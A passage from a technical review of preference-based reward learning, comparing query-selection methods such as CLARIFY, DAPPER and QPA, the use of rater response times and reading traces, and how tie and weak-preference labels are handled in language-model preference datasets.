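| Medium | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| Long | 10% | 90% | 53% |

The rater could choose between the options in 43% of the available pairs and 74% of those in the pool. Pairs at medium distances still make up a large share of the pool because there are many more pairs at those distances.

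### How much clearer CLARIFY's queries are

The table gives the clarity ratio, in per cent, for four tasks with the simulated rater at the 50% threshold. PT is *Preference Transformer*, which uses a different kind of reward model. MR and PT appear to draw their pairs at random, while OPRL uses disagreement sampling.

| Task | MR | PT | OPRL | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 47.0 | 43.9 | 31.7 | 76.3 |
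| Hammer a nail | 50.3 | 49.3 | 12.7 | 62.7 |
| Sweep an object | 36.7 | 31.7 | 25.6 | 68.7 |
| Walk | 36.3 | 37.9 | 15.6 | 46.9 |

If MR's pairs are random, these figures also provide the comparison missing from the second section's argument that disagreement sampling favours close pairs. OPRL's queries were less clear than MR's on all four tasks, and on the hammer task the rater could judge only about a quarter as many of OPRL's queries as of MR's. CLARIFY's last step ranks queries by disagreement, as OPRL does, so its map more than offsets the bias towards close pairs.

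Mu and colleagues then answered queries themselves on the walking task, with 100 queries per run and three runs per method:

| Measure | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity ratio | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Label accuracy | 87.1% | 66.7% |
| Policy's return | 421 | 266 |

CLARIFY's advantage over OPRL in clarity was much smaller with people than with the simulated rater, which could judge three times as many of CLARIFY's walking queries as of OPRL's. There were only three runs, so the 10-point difference between the human clarity ratios could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences in accuracy and return.

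Out of 100 queries, CLARIFY's raters gave about 55 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 37 skips. OPRL's raters gave about 36 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 47 skips. Halving the wrong answers probably mattered more than avoiding ten skips. If the errors were random and a perfect answer provided one bit of information, CLARIFY's answers would provide about 28 bits in total and OPRL's about 4. The true difference is smaller if most errors were on close pairs, where a mistake does less harm.

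The paper doesn't mention blinding, so the authors may have known which method had chosen each pair. The test also slightly understates CLARIFY's effect on clarity, because CLARIFY draws its first batch of queries at random, and that batch made up 20 of the 100 queries in these runs.

### A baseline with two different scores

CLARIFY's paper gives MR two different scores for turning the dial under the same conditions, 14% in the main benchmark and 57% in a second table, which compares CLARIFY and MR with different numbers of queries. The second table also gives MR 61% for sweeping, compared with 23% in the benchmark.

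The 57% and 61% exactly match OPRL's scores in the main benchmark. The standard deviation for sweeping also matches, but for the dial it is 5 points in one table and 25 in the other. The most likely explanation is that the second table lists OPRL's results under MR's name.

If so, the second table is a useful comparison with disagreement sampling:

| Queries | Dial: CLARIFY | Dial: "MR" | Sweep: CLARIFY | Sweep: "MR" |
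|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 500 | 77% | 51% | 69% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 57% | 68% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 59% | 69% | 63% |

CLARIFY would then have done better with 500 queries than OPRL did with 2,000. If the scores really are MR's, the main benchmark understates its performance by about 40 points on both tasks, and much of CLARIFY's lead over MR disappears.

Mu and colleagues describe CLARIFY without its two losses as performing like OPRL, but in a third table that version swept the object successfully 40% of the time, compared with OPRL's 61% in the benchmark. The exact size of CLARIFY's advantage is uncertain until someone reruns these baselines.

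### DAPPER: training policies that people can tell apart

S-EPOA and CLARIFY choose among clips that already exist or that known skills can produce. DAPPER also changes what the robot learns to do. In the usual training loop, each policy continues from the previous one and tends to behave like it, which Kadokawa and colleagues call policy bias. DAPPER therefore starts again with an untrained policy after every update of the reward model. Each round has three steps:

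1. The new policy trains on a mixture of two rewards, $0.4\,R^H+0.6\,R^D$. $R^H$ comes from the reward model. $R^D$ comes from a second network, the discriminator, which predicts whether a person could choose between two policies. It is the average of those predictions over all earlier policies.
2. A rater compares clips from the new policy with clips from earlier ones, in ten queries.
3. The reward model trains on the queries that the rater decided. The discriminator trains on all of them, learning to give a high probability to decided pairs and a low one to "can't decide" pairs.

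Because the discriminator learns from people's answers, it can learn that a crouching robot and a tall one are hard to rank even though they look different. A variant that rewarded policies just for being far from earlier ones also produced many pairs the rater could judge, but it explored too much and converged less well. DAPPER's $R^D$ can also reward a policy that is obviously worse than all the earlier ones, since it is easy to tell apart from them, and only $R^H$ steers the robot away from such policies.

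DAPPER is also designed to favour earlier policies that the discriminator can easily tell apart from the new one. The chance of picking an earlier policy is proportional to $e^{\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the discriminator's prediction. Kadokawa and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001. Since $D$ is a probability, the easiest policy to tell apart is at most 0.1% more likely to be picked than the hardest. If they ran the formula as printed, the selection was practically random, and the clearer queries came from the policies themselves.

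#### Query counts at three thresholds

For the main tests, Kadokawa and colleagues used a simulated rater that can't decide when the normalised difference is below a threshold. They chose thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 after their study with five participants. They counted training as successful when the robot's error fell below 0.02, which for a level robot means within about 1 centimetre of the ideal height. They stopped counting at 2,000 queries and ran each method five times.

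These thresholds are demanding. At a threshold of 0.2, a level robot must be more than 11 centimetres too high or too low before the rater prefers the ideal robot, and at 0.3 it must be more than 17 centimetres off. At 0.4, no height error within the study's range is large enough unless the robot also tilts. Real participants were more capable than these thresholds imply, since they could choose on about 40% of even the closest pairs.

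DAPPER needed the fewest queries at every threshold, though it needed more as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.4, DAPPER without $R^D$ needed more than three times as many queries as the full method, and methods that compare clips from a single policy did not succeed within 2,000 queries. Kadokawa and colleagues say DAPPER needs about a tenth as many queries as earlier approaches, though still hundreds.

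A learner can find the ideal height to within 1 centimetre from such a coarse rater because it can compare good robots with ones that are much too tall and ones that are much too low. If the rater rejects both extremes, the best height must lie between them. The reward model in these tests also received body height and tilt directly as inputs, which makes this inference much easier than working from raw joint movements. With six features to learn instead of two, DAPPER needed more queries, and the other methods struggled to find any pairs that the rater could judge.

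DAPPER also beat the single-policy baseline when the threshold was zero and the rater could decide every query, so some of its advantage comes from more varied behaviour, whether or not the queries are clearer. But DAPPER failed when Kadokawa and colleagues raised the threshold well above the range they had seen in people. Some failure is unavoidable at high thresholds, because the worst robot in the study's range has an error of 0.71, and no rater could decide any pair at a threshold above that.

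#### A machine rater and the cost of waiting

Kadokawa and colleagues also replaced the simulated rater with GPT-5, which estimated the robot's height and tilt from three frames of each clip. The model rarely chose "can't decide" without being told to, so the researchers instructed it to choose that answer unless a statistical test found a difference.

With up to 1,000 queries, GPT-5 left 24% of DAPPER's pairs and 47% of the baseline's undecided. Its accuracy on the rest was 85% for DAPPER and 62% for the baseline. The final error was 0.005 for DAPPER's robot and 0.318 for the baseline's, the latter equivalent to a level robot standing 18 centimetres too high or too low. Clearer pairs can evidently help a weak machine rater too, although three frames are little data for a statistical test.

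DAPPER's queries are clearer, but the rater has to wait for them. Each new policy took 12 to 13 minutes to train, while a person would need about 70 seconds to answer the ten queries that follow. If a task takes 300 queries, the rater spends 35 minutes answering, spread over nearly seven hours. DAPPER still finished sooner than the baseline at the middle threshold. Cutting the baseline's training to a tenth of its length made the baseline faster, but it still took about twice as long as DAPPER. Cutting the training further led to more rounds and more time spent answering.

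### Clear answers that the model can already predict

The clearest pairs can waste raters' time. Every rater will prefer a robot that walks to one that lies on its back, but a half-trained reward model will already rank the two the same way, so the answer adds little information. This may partly explain why Metcalf and colleagues' highest-agreement pairs were often worse for training than random ones.

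CLARIFY and DAPPER each provide some evidence on this objection. Mu and colleagues tried a version of CLARIFY that selected only pairs at the distances where clear answers were most common. In the made-up example above, it would select only pairs at the long distances. This version succeeded 61% of the time on the dial and 49% on sweeping, compared with 78% and 68% for the normal version. On sweeping it also did worse than OPRL, which reached 61% in the main benchmark even though the rater could judge only a quarter of its queries. Mu and colleagues suspect that the clearest queries were too similar to one another, but they didn't measure this, and the queries may instead have been varied but predictable.

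Kadokawa and colleagues saw the same pattern when they increased $\alpha$, which makes DAPPER favour pairs that the discriminator rates as easy. The rater could judge more of the queries, but the robot learned more slowly because DAPPER kept selecting the same kinds of easy pair.

CLARIFY guards against obvious comparisons by sampling across a range of distances and then choosing by disagreement. DAPPER relies mainly on a supply of new policies, which it chooses almost at random for comparison. S-EPOA multiplies the skill difference by the disagreement, so a pair scores lower if the model can already rank it easily. But Mu and colleagues didn't test the score without the disagreement factor, so that factor's contribution is unknown. The skill difference also comes from the current reward model. If that model wrongly rates an excellent skill and a poor one alike, S-EPOA will calculate little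 difference between them, even though an easy question would correct this kind of mistake.

The best queries have a large true difference between the clips, which makes them clear to a person, but the model can't predict the answer because it hasn't learned that difference yet. The 95/5 query in the second section is an example. These queries usually involve behaviour that is new to the model. In a fixed store of recordings, they become rarer as the reward model improves, and no selection rule can add more. A method that trains new policies can keep producing them, but it needs more computation.

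### Queries about what the policy does now

A clear and informative query can still be useless to the robot if it concerns behaviour the robot no longer produces. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is trying to pick up blocks. The system asks the rater about avoiding harm to people, because the reward model's predictions about that are uncertain. The answer improves the reward model but doesn't help the robot learn to grip a block.

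Hu and colleagues tested the idea on a task in which a point moves across a square towards a goal. Both random selection and disagreement sampling mostly picked clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. Their method, QPA, instead draws random pairs from the policy's most recent runs, usually the last ten. QPA uses a single reward model, so it cannot measure disagreement. It also takes half of the policy's training data from those recent runs and cuts each answered pair into 20 shorter ones. It clearly beat PEBBLE and SURF on six tasks in which simulated robots walk, run or stand.

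QPA did worse when Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole history of training. They conclude that a small budget is better used to guide the current policy than to search for better behaviour elsewhere.

However, the simulated rater never made a mistake. Clips from the last ten runs of one policy tend to look alike, which doesn't matter when the rater can compare their exact returns, but a person would often have to skip or guess. The problem should get worse late in training, when the policy has settled into one way of moving.

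#### Variety close to the current policy

In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) used a simulated rater that answers inconsistently when two behaviours have similar returns. Existing methods, including QPA, did substantially worse with such a rater, and *PB²* was considerably more robust. Driss and colleagues also argue that QPA can get stuck, because it only asks about the current policy's behaviour and so may never discover behaviour the rater would prefer.

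*PB²* trains several policies at once. One of them, the anchor, maximises the learned reward. The others also earn a bonus when a classifier can recognise from a state which policy produced it. A policy whose learned reward falls below a set fraction of the anchor's loses this bonus until it is back above that level. The queries then compare clips from different policies that are all reasonably good.

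The classifier can detect that two policies behave differently but not whether a person would prefer one. Two equally good walking styles would receive the full bonus and still produce a tie. DAPPER's discriminator can avoid such pairs because it learns from "can't decide" answers. However, unlike DAPPER, *PB²* sets a firm limit on how bad its varied policies may become.

Driss and colleagues also tried replacing the bonus with a separate copy of the reward model for each policy. The copies soon became similar, and the policies behaved much like QPA's. This is another problem for disagreement sampling, which relies on the same kind of copies.

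Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, look for pairs of clips that clearly differ in movement. For each clip they measure how much the robot's hand moves and the main line along which it moves. They keep the 30% of pairs with the most movement and from those choose the pairs whose lines differ most. On six robot-arm tasks, adding *SENIOR* raised average success from 53% to 86% for PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% for MRN. QPA averaged 53%.

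These results don't show that the pairs are easier for people. The simulated rater was perfect, so clearer movement couldn't make its answers more accurate, and *SENIOR* also gives the robot a bonus for exploring states that raters have favoured. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, performance fell sharply. The method may also compare directions incorrectly, because it uses principal component analysis, which finds the line the hand moved along but not which way it moved. Unless the code corrects for this, two clips of the same movement could receive the score for opposite movements.

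#### Relevance and clarity in the same pair

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, choose clips that the current policy would be likely to produce, instead of assuming that recent clips are relevant. They warn that this alone gives guidance that is too local, and that the model overfits to early answers. They therefore reset the reward model and the network that estimates future reward when that network's outputs suggest a problem.

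*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* has the robot explore just beyond its current behaviour, then mixes queries about familiar and unfamiliar clips. *OPRIDE* (2026) works with fixed recordings, so the robot collects no new behaviour. It uses differences in estimated value between recorded runs to choose the queries that should help most in finding the best policy.

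Relevance and clarity conflict most when both clips come from the current policy. DAPPER avoids this conflict by pairing a clip from the newest policy with one from an older policy. The rater's answer then concerns something the robot does now, and the older clip provides a visible contrast. Hu and colleagues' experiment with older clips doesn't rule out this approach, because it drew whole queries from the full history and used a rater who needed no contrast. A direct test would have people judge pairs of two recent clips and pairs of one recent and one old clip, then compare the policies trained on each kind after the same number of minutes.

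## Response time, reading traces and stated confidence

How long a person takes to answer a query, whether they look back and forth between the options, and how sure they feel could each help a learner distinguish a strong preference from a weak one, which a single choice cannot do. Response time is especially attractive because a system can record it without asking the rater for anything extra.

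### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain quick decisions between two options with the drift-diffusion model. While a person compares the options, evidence builds up as a running total that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the better option at a rate $g$, the preference gap, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person picks the first option if the total reaches an upper barrier at $a$, and the second if it reaches a lower barrier at $-a$. A more cautious person has barriers further from zero and needs more evidence before choosing.

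The probability of picking the first option is

$$P(\text{first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ag}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a lead of $2ag$. The drift-diffusion model adds a prediction about time. Score the choice $c$ as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, so that the total at the moment of decision is $ac$. The noise averages out to zero, so the average total at that moment must also equal the drift rate multiplied by the mean decision time:

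$$a\,E[c]=g\,E[t]\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{E[c]}{E[t]}=\frac{g}{a}$$

For a person with fixed barriers, the mean choice divided by the mean decision time is therefore proportional to the preference gap. The mean choice is $\tanh(ag)$ and the mean time is $\frac{a}{g}\tanh(ag)$, or $a^2$ when the gap is zero. With a barrier of 1, the model gives:

| Gap | Better option chosen | Mean choice | Mean time | Information from the choice alone |
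|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

A person with a gap of 4 chooses almost exactly as they would with a gap of 2, but takes half as long. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The speed of each skip might show which products the customers dislike most, which the skips alone don't.

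### Times help most on easy pairs

The last column of the table gives the Fisher information, which measures how precisely repeated answers determine the size of the gap. It doesn't measure how quickly they reveal which option is better, which is why close pairs score highest. If the learner also records the time, the information equals the mean decision time. At a gap of 2, that is nearly seven times what the choice alone provides, but at a gap of 0.2 it is only 3% more.

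Li, Zhang and colleagues compare the same two quantities and reach the same conclusion. In their simulations, response times improved learning when preferences were strong and made little difference when preferences were weak. Response times therefore don't help much with the queries that raters find hardest. They could instead make clear queries more informative. Methods such as CLARIFY and DAPPER are designed to find these queries, but a reward model can often already predict the answers.

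A long decision is only weak evidence of a near-tie. In the second section's example, a single tie raised the probability of no gap, rather than a lead of 2, from 50% to 68%. With a barrier of 1, a decision is equally strong evidence only if it takes about 2.4 times as long as the average decision on an equal pair. Only about 7% of decisions on equal pairs take that long, whereas the simulated rater in that example called 46% of equal pairs a tie. If both models are right, a tie button is much better than response time at finding equal pairs.

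### Learning from one answer per pair

The formula divides the average choice by the average response time, but most preference datasets have only one answer per pair. Dividing a single choice by a single time overstates the gap on average, because a few very fast answers produce very large ratios. With a barrier of 1, the ratio averages 0.36 when the true gap is 0.2, and 2.93 when the true gap is 2.

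Li, Zhang and colleagues average the answers to each query before dividing, then use linear regression to combine results across queries. To test this, they took three datasets of real food choices, made by 42, 31 and 39 people, fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's choices and response times, and used the models to simulate new answers. The learner had to find the option a person liked best within a fixed number of seconds. In all three datasets, it made fewer mistakes with response times than without them. A version that used only choices and looked for close pairs did worse than one that didn't look for them, partly because close pairs take longer to answer.

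Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid the need for repeated answers by training a second model to predict the mean time $\hat t$ for each pair. That prediction will contain errors, so they also use a rough first estimate of the gap, $\tilde g$, which can come from choices alone. The final estimate $g$ minimises

$$\left(c-(t-\hat t)\,\tilde g-g\,\hat t\right)^2$$

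averaged over the data. Suppose the true gap is 2, the predicted time is 10% too long and the first estimate of the gap is 20% too large. Dividing the mean choice by the predicted time would give 1.82. The corrected formula gives 2.04, because the two errors enter only as a product, and 10% of 20% is just 2%.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their own estimate grows only linearly. They tested the method on artificial rewards and on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of images generated from text prompts, simulating both the choices and the response times. Their method had the lowest error in every test. But the simulated times followed the drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, so these tests can't show whether real raters' response times follow it.

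*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, using only the order of response times within a group of similar judgments, such as those from one rater. Suppose a rater chooses between two answers in 1.2 seconds and between another two in 2.3 seconds. Training then encourages the reward model to give the first pair the larger reward gap, without specifying how much larger. For a group with only one judgment, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

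In simulations where each group of answers had its own typical speed, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry training while using 61 to 83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices and response times in several ways, including some that did not follow the drift-diffusion model. When they shuffled the times, performance dropped significantly, so the gain came from the times and not just the new training method.

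### Raters who want different things

When raters disagree, the majority choice can hide how strongly the minority prefers the other option. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the first option by 0.5 and 30% prefer the second by 2. With a barrier of 1, the first option wins 52% of the choices, although the average preference favours the second by 0.25. The raters who favour the second option decide in about half the time the others take, so a learner that recorded decision times could detect their stronger preference.

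Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can be used to recover the average preference of anonymous raters, even if each answers only once. They replace the simple ratio with a weight that depends on the response time and is correct on average for any gap. With a barrier of 1, an answer after 0.2 units of time counts as a preference of 4.0, after 0.5 units as 1.0, after 1 unit as 0.16 and after 2 units as 0.004.

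The fastest answers therefore count by far the most, which is risky if some of them are careless clicks. The method's estimate of the barrier also depends mainly on the fastest answers. Echenique and colleagues also assume that all raters are equally cautious. Under the drift-diffusion model, someone with a barrier half as high appears to have preferences twice as strong, so hasty raters in a pool would have more influence than careful ones.

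Echenique and colleagues tested the method on recorded choices and response times from 98 people, who chose between less money today and 10 dollars later. They took the correct answer to be the average of preferences estimated separately for each person from their choices. With choices alone, the direction of the learned preference was already close to this average, within about 6.5 degrees, and adding response times brought it within about 4 degrees.

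*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) examines whether a model can predict the choices of a new kind of rater from a few examples, without retraining. One experiment tested GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated choices and response times. Adding the response times raised its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of rater from 69% to 88%, but lowered it on familiar kinds from 93% to 91%.

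They then used real choices and times from 42 people in a food-choice experiment, one of the three datasets that Li, Zhang and colleagues had used:

| Examples from the new raters | Unfamiliar raters, choices only | Unfamiliar raters, with times | Familiar raters, choices only | Familiar raters, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 8 | 63% | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| 16 | 63% | 71% | 68% | 71% |

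For unfamiliar raters, 8 examples with response times gave better predictions than 16 without. This is the best evidence here that real response times could reduce the number of queries. But the experiment was small, and the model's inputs included each person's ratings of the foods. A reward model for robots or text has to learn what people like from much less convenient inputs.

Sun and colleagues also say that adapting to new raters from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof is for a simplified network with a single linear layer. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the relevant features are known, ordinary logistic regression can recover a new rater's reward from choices alone, given enough of them. Response times may reduce the number needed.

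### Real times on language-model answers

Kaufmann and colleagues ran a harder test on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of language-model answers. Four people judged each pair, and the dataset records how long each judgement took. The researchers trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgement per pair and repeated every experiment 30 times with different splits of the data.

The table compares ordinary Bradley-Terry training with ResponseRank, which was tested with four ways of deciding which preferences were stronger. The scores are percentages on two standard tests of reward models.

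| Training method | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| ResponseRank, random order | 47.7 | 76.3 |
| ResponseRank, response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| ResponseRank, agreement among raters | 55.6 | 80.0 |

Real response times did no better than a random order, and worse than ignoring strength. On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, response times again did about as well as a random order (72.4% and 72.2%).

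MultiPref's response times are unusually poor for this purpose because they include more than the time spent choosing an answer. Raters also had to judge several qualities separately, say how strong their preference was and give reasons. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that times from a simpler task, in which people only choose, might work better. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, so such data are scarce.

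### What people read before they choose

Reading traces offer more detail than a single response time. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of language-model answers. They recruited 300 people online to judge ten pairs each, so three people judged every pair. The screen blurred all the text except where the mouse was pointing, and the system recorded the mouse's movements to estimate what people were reading.

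de Langis and colleagues divided the screen into the prompt and the two answers. They counted a section as reread if the person left it and later came back, spending at least a second there. This happened in 54% of judgements. People returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the rejected answer in 25%. They also skipped more words in the rejected answer, especially near the end, so many had probably made up their minds before finishing it.

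The researchers then compared pairs of raters who made the same choice with pairs who made different choices:

- Rereading was more common among people who agreed.
- Going back and forth between the two answers, which happened in about 18% of judgements, was more common among people who disagreed.
- People who disagreed moved between sections slightly more often, 2.56 times on average compared with 2.42.
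- People who disagreed also read more slowly, taking 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

These differences are statistically significant but small. The number of moves differs by only about a seventh of a standard deviation, so it would be a poor way to identify individual doubtful answers. The tests may also overstate significance, because the same person's reading can appear in two comparisons for each pair of answers.

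In PreferRead, rereading did not depend on how similar the two answers were in meaning, as measured by a language model. Rereading could still be linked to near-ties in quality, because two very different answers can be equally good. PreferRead's only measure of how close the answers were in quality is how often people agreed.

Rereading a chosen answer may be a final check, while going back and forth between answers suggests indecision. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging people who reread repeatedly as possibly unsure, but by their own results, filtering labels this way could remove some of the more reliable judgements. Going back and forth would be a better warning sign, but the study didn't ask people how sure they felt, so linking this behaviour to indecision is an interpretation.

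Mouse tracking also changes the task. In a pilot survey, 7 of the 68 respondents complained about it, mostly because it slowed their reading. People might reread more freely without the blurred text, so the same patterns may not appear on an ordinary screen.

### Other reasons for a slow answer

Reading takes far longer than the decisions that the drift-diffusion model describes. In the models that Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted to food choices, a person with average caution needs about 1 to 2 seconds to decide between equally good options. At PreferRead's reading speeds, two answers of average length take about 90 seconds to read. Even if people decide between texts in the same way, small changes in reading speed could hide the entire effect of a near-tie on response time.

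The model allows for this with a non-decision time, which covers seeing and understanding the options. Researchers often treat it as a constant and subtract it from the response time. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving it in made little difference for food choices, where it averaged 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. Sawarni and colleagues warn that for text it may depend on what the person has to read.

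Kaufmann and colleagues found that comparing response times only between texts of similar length did not make them a better guide to preference strength on MultiPref. The typical rater's times had a correlation of +0.47 with text length, but times had a correlation of only −0.05 with agreement among raters, the best available measure of preference strength. Comparing times within each rater strengthened the correlation with agreement slightly to −0.08, but also grouping texts by length weakened it to −0.05 again. Longer texts tended to have slightly weaker agreement, so controlling for length removed part of the useful signal along with the effect of reading time.

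Comparing each rater only with themselves accounts for differences in speed between people, but a rater's caution can also vary from query to query. With a gap of 0.2, raising the barrier from 1 to 2 increases the mean decision time from 0.99 to 3.80 and accuracy from 60% to 69%. The slower answers are then more reliable, but a learner that treats slowness as a sign of weak preference would give them less weight. PreferRead's results are consistent with this concern, since rereading takes time but was associated with higher agreement.

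Distraction can distort averages badly. Suppose a rater answers ten queries with a gap of 2, taking the expected 0.48 units of time on average, but an interruption adds 20 units to one answer. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time now gives a gap of about 0.4. Several remedies exist:

- Sawarni and colleagues propose a version of their method that limits how much any one long time can count.
- For one of the food datasets, Li, Zhang and colleagues excluded times below 200 milliseconds or far above the average. They also suggest using eye tracking to detect when people stop paying attention.
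- ResponseRank uses only the order of the times, so an answer delayed by 20 units has no more effect than any other answer that comes last in its group.

Short robot clips avoid some of these problems because there is no text to skim and, if every clip lasts 1.5 seconds, viewing time is nearly the same for every query. But none of these studies trained a reward model on the response times of people comparing robot clips. In their robot and driving simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues used differences in return as a stand-in for preference strength. The resulting policies generally did better than those from ordinary training, but many of the differences in performance were within the margin of error.

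### Asking raters how sure they are

A system can also ask raters directly how strong their preference is. For example, a rater might move a slider towards the better of two robot clips, a little for a slight preference and all the way for a strong one. The method from the first section that accepts values between 0 and 1 is a numerical version of this.

An answer of 0.87 can be used in ordinary training as the label (0.87, 0.13). Training then moves the first clip's lead in reward towards 1.9, the logarithm of 0.87/0.13, instead of widening it indefinitely. But another rater with the same preference might enter 0.70, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.85, so differences in how raters use the scale become differences in reward.

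The wording of the question also matters, because confidence in a preference is different from its strength. A rater can be completely sure that one robot walks slightly faster, or think that one clip is probably much better but be unsure because it is hard to see. The drift-diffusion model can't separate these cases, because a single drift rate determines both how consistently and how quickly a person chooses. Asking about confidence and strength separately could distinguish them, but would take more of the rater's time.

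Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that sliders and ratings complicate the interface and require more mental effort than a simple choice. The objection is reasonable, but results from MultiPref suggest that the extra answer can be more useful than response time. Its raters marked each preference as slight or clear, a simple version of the graded scales often used for language-model answers. Ranking preferences by this stated strength led to a RewardBench 2 score 6 points higher than ranking them by response time.

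However, using stated strength gained only 0.6 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kaufmann and colleagues paired slight preferences only with clear ones from the same rater, to allow for differences in raters' habits. Slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, so about a third of the answers were left unpaired and went through ordinary training.

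Agreement among raters was the most useful signal, raising the score by 3 points. With it, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry training's final score using about 30% fewer pairs. But it took more human effort, because measuring agreement required four judgements per pair, while Bradley-Terry training used one. At those rates, 70 pairs for ResponseRank require 280 judgements, compared with 100 judgements for 100 pairs in Bradley-Terry training.

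## Raters of language-model answers: ties, weak preferences and changed minds

MultiPref, the dataset on which response times did poorly, let its raters call a tie, but many other datasets of preferences over text don't. Dataset designers disagree about which answers an unsure rater should be able to give, and their choice affects how many close pairs the data contain and what the labels mean.

### Buttons for an unsure reader

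Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models (2023). Raters had to choose one of two answers, then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". A rater with no preference still had to pick an answer, but could show the doubt by choosing the last label.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, also left out the unsure option. Their scale has three strengths of preference for each answer, the weakest being "slightly better", and no midpoint. They wanted to discourage raters from staying neutral and make them look harder for small differences. Raters could also answer "neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that it didn't matter which was better, and they skipped some tasks they couldn't judge. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used the same scale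 with over 6,400 raters and more than four times as many pairs.

Public arenas such as Chatbot Arena let voters declare a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three arena datasets with about 160,000 votes in total. Draws made up 30 to 40% of the votes in each.

| Collection | What an unsure rater can do | Weak or tied share | What happens to these pairs |
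|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Choose, then mark "negligibly better / unsure" | At least a third slight or negligible | Training keeps them |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | Choose "slightly better" | 33% slight, 22% averaging to equal | Training keeps the slight ones and drops the equal ones |
| Arena votes (Tang and colleagues) | Call a draw | 30–40% draws | Each draw pulls the two models' ratings together |

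In *Llama 2*'s helpfulness test, at least a third of the pairs had one of the two weaker preference labels. This lower bound comes from how well the reward model predicted the raters' choices. Its accuracy was at least 67.5% for the two stronger labels and at least 54.7% for the two weaker ones. If less than a third of the pairs had a weak label, its overall accuracy would have been higher than the actual 63.2%.

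Some arenas split ties into two kinds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one with buttons for "both good" and "both bad". Coding the votes as numbers can easily lose this distinction. LMArena (2025), the company behind Chatbot Arena, released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a research version of such data, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or "both bad" as 0. Fitting a ranking directly to those codes would count a rejection of both models as a win for one of them.

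As Meta's models improved, the share of ratings marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to choosing getting harder when both answers are good. This is more direct evidence than Metcalf and colleagues' robot study that late queries are harder. However, Meta also asked raters to write more complex prompts over time, and the average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

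Raters' habits may matter too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences, while the raters for the multilingual part, from a company called Translated, gave more slight ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies train raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older source. Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, where slight preferences were common, and the coding prompts came from the same older source but drew clear preferences.

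### What forced choices hide

If raters guess when forced to choose, something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, may decide their choice. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second answer slightly more often than the first, mostly because of weak preferences. They called the second answer slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first slightly better in 14.8%. For stronger preferences, the figures were 23.1% and 21.7%. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters may favour whatever they read last. If differences between models were the only cause, the gap should also have been clear among stronger preferences, so the pattern suggests that order sometimes decides the choice when answers are close. The effect may not be general, since de Langis and colleagues found no position bias in PreferRead.

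Asking several people about each pair should expose guesses, but the method of combining their answers can hide them again. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three answers that agreed most, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose two answers are equally good and every rater picks "slightly better" for one side at random:

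| Raters | Chance that the pair averages to equal | Chance that it gets a slight preference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 38% | 63% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

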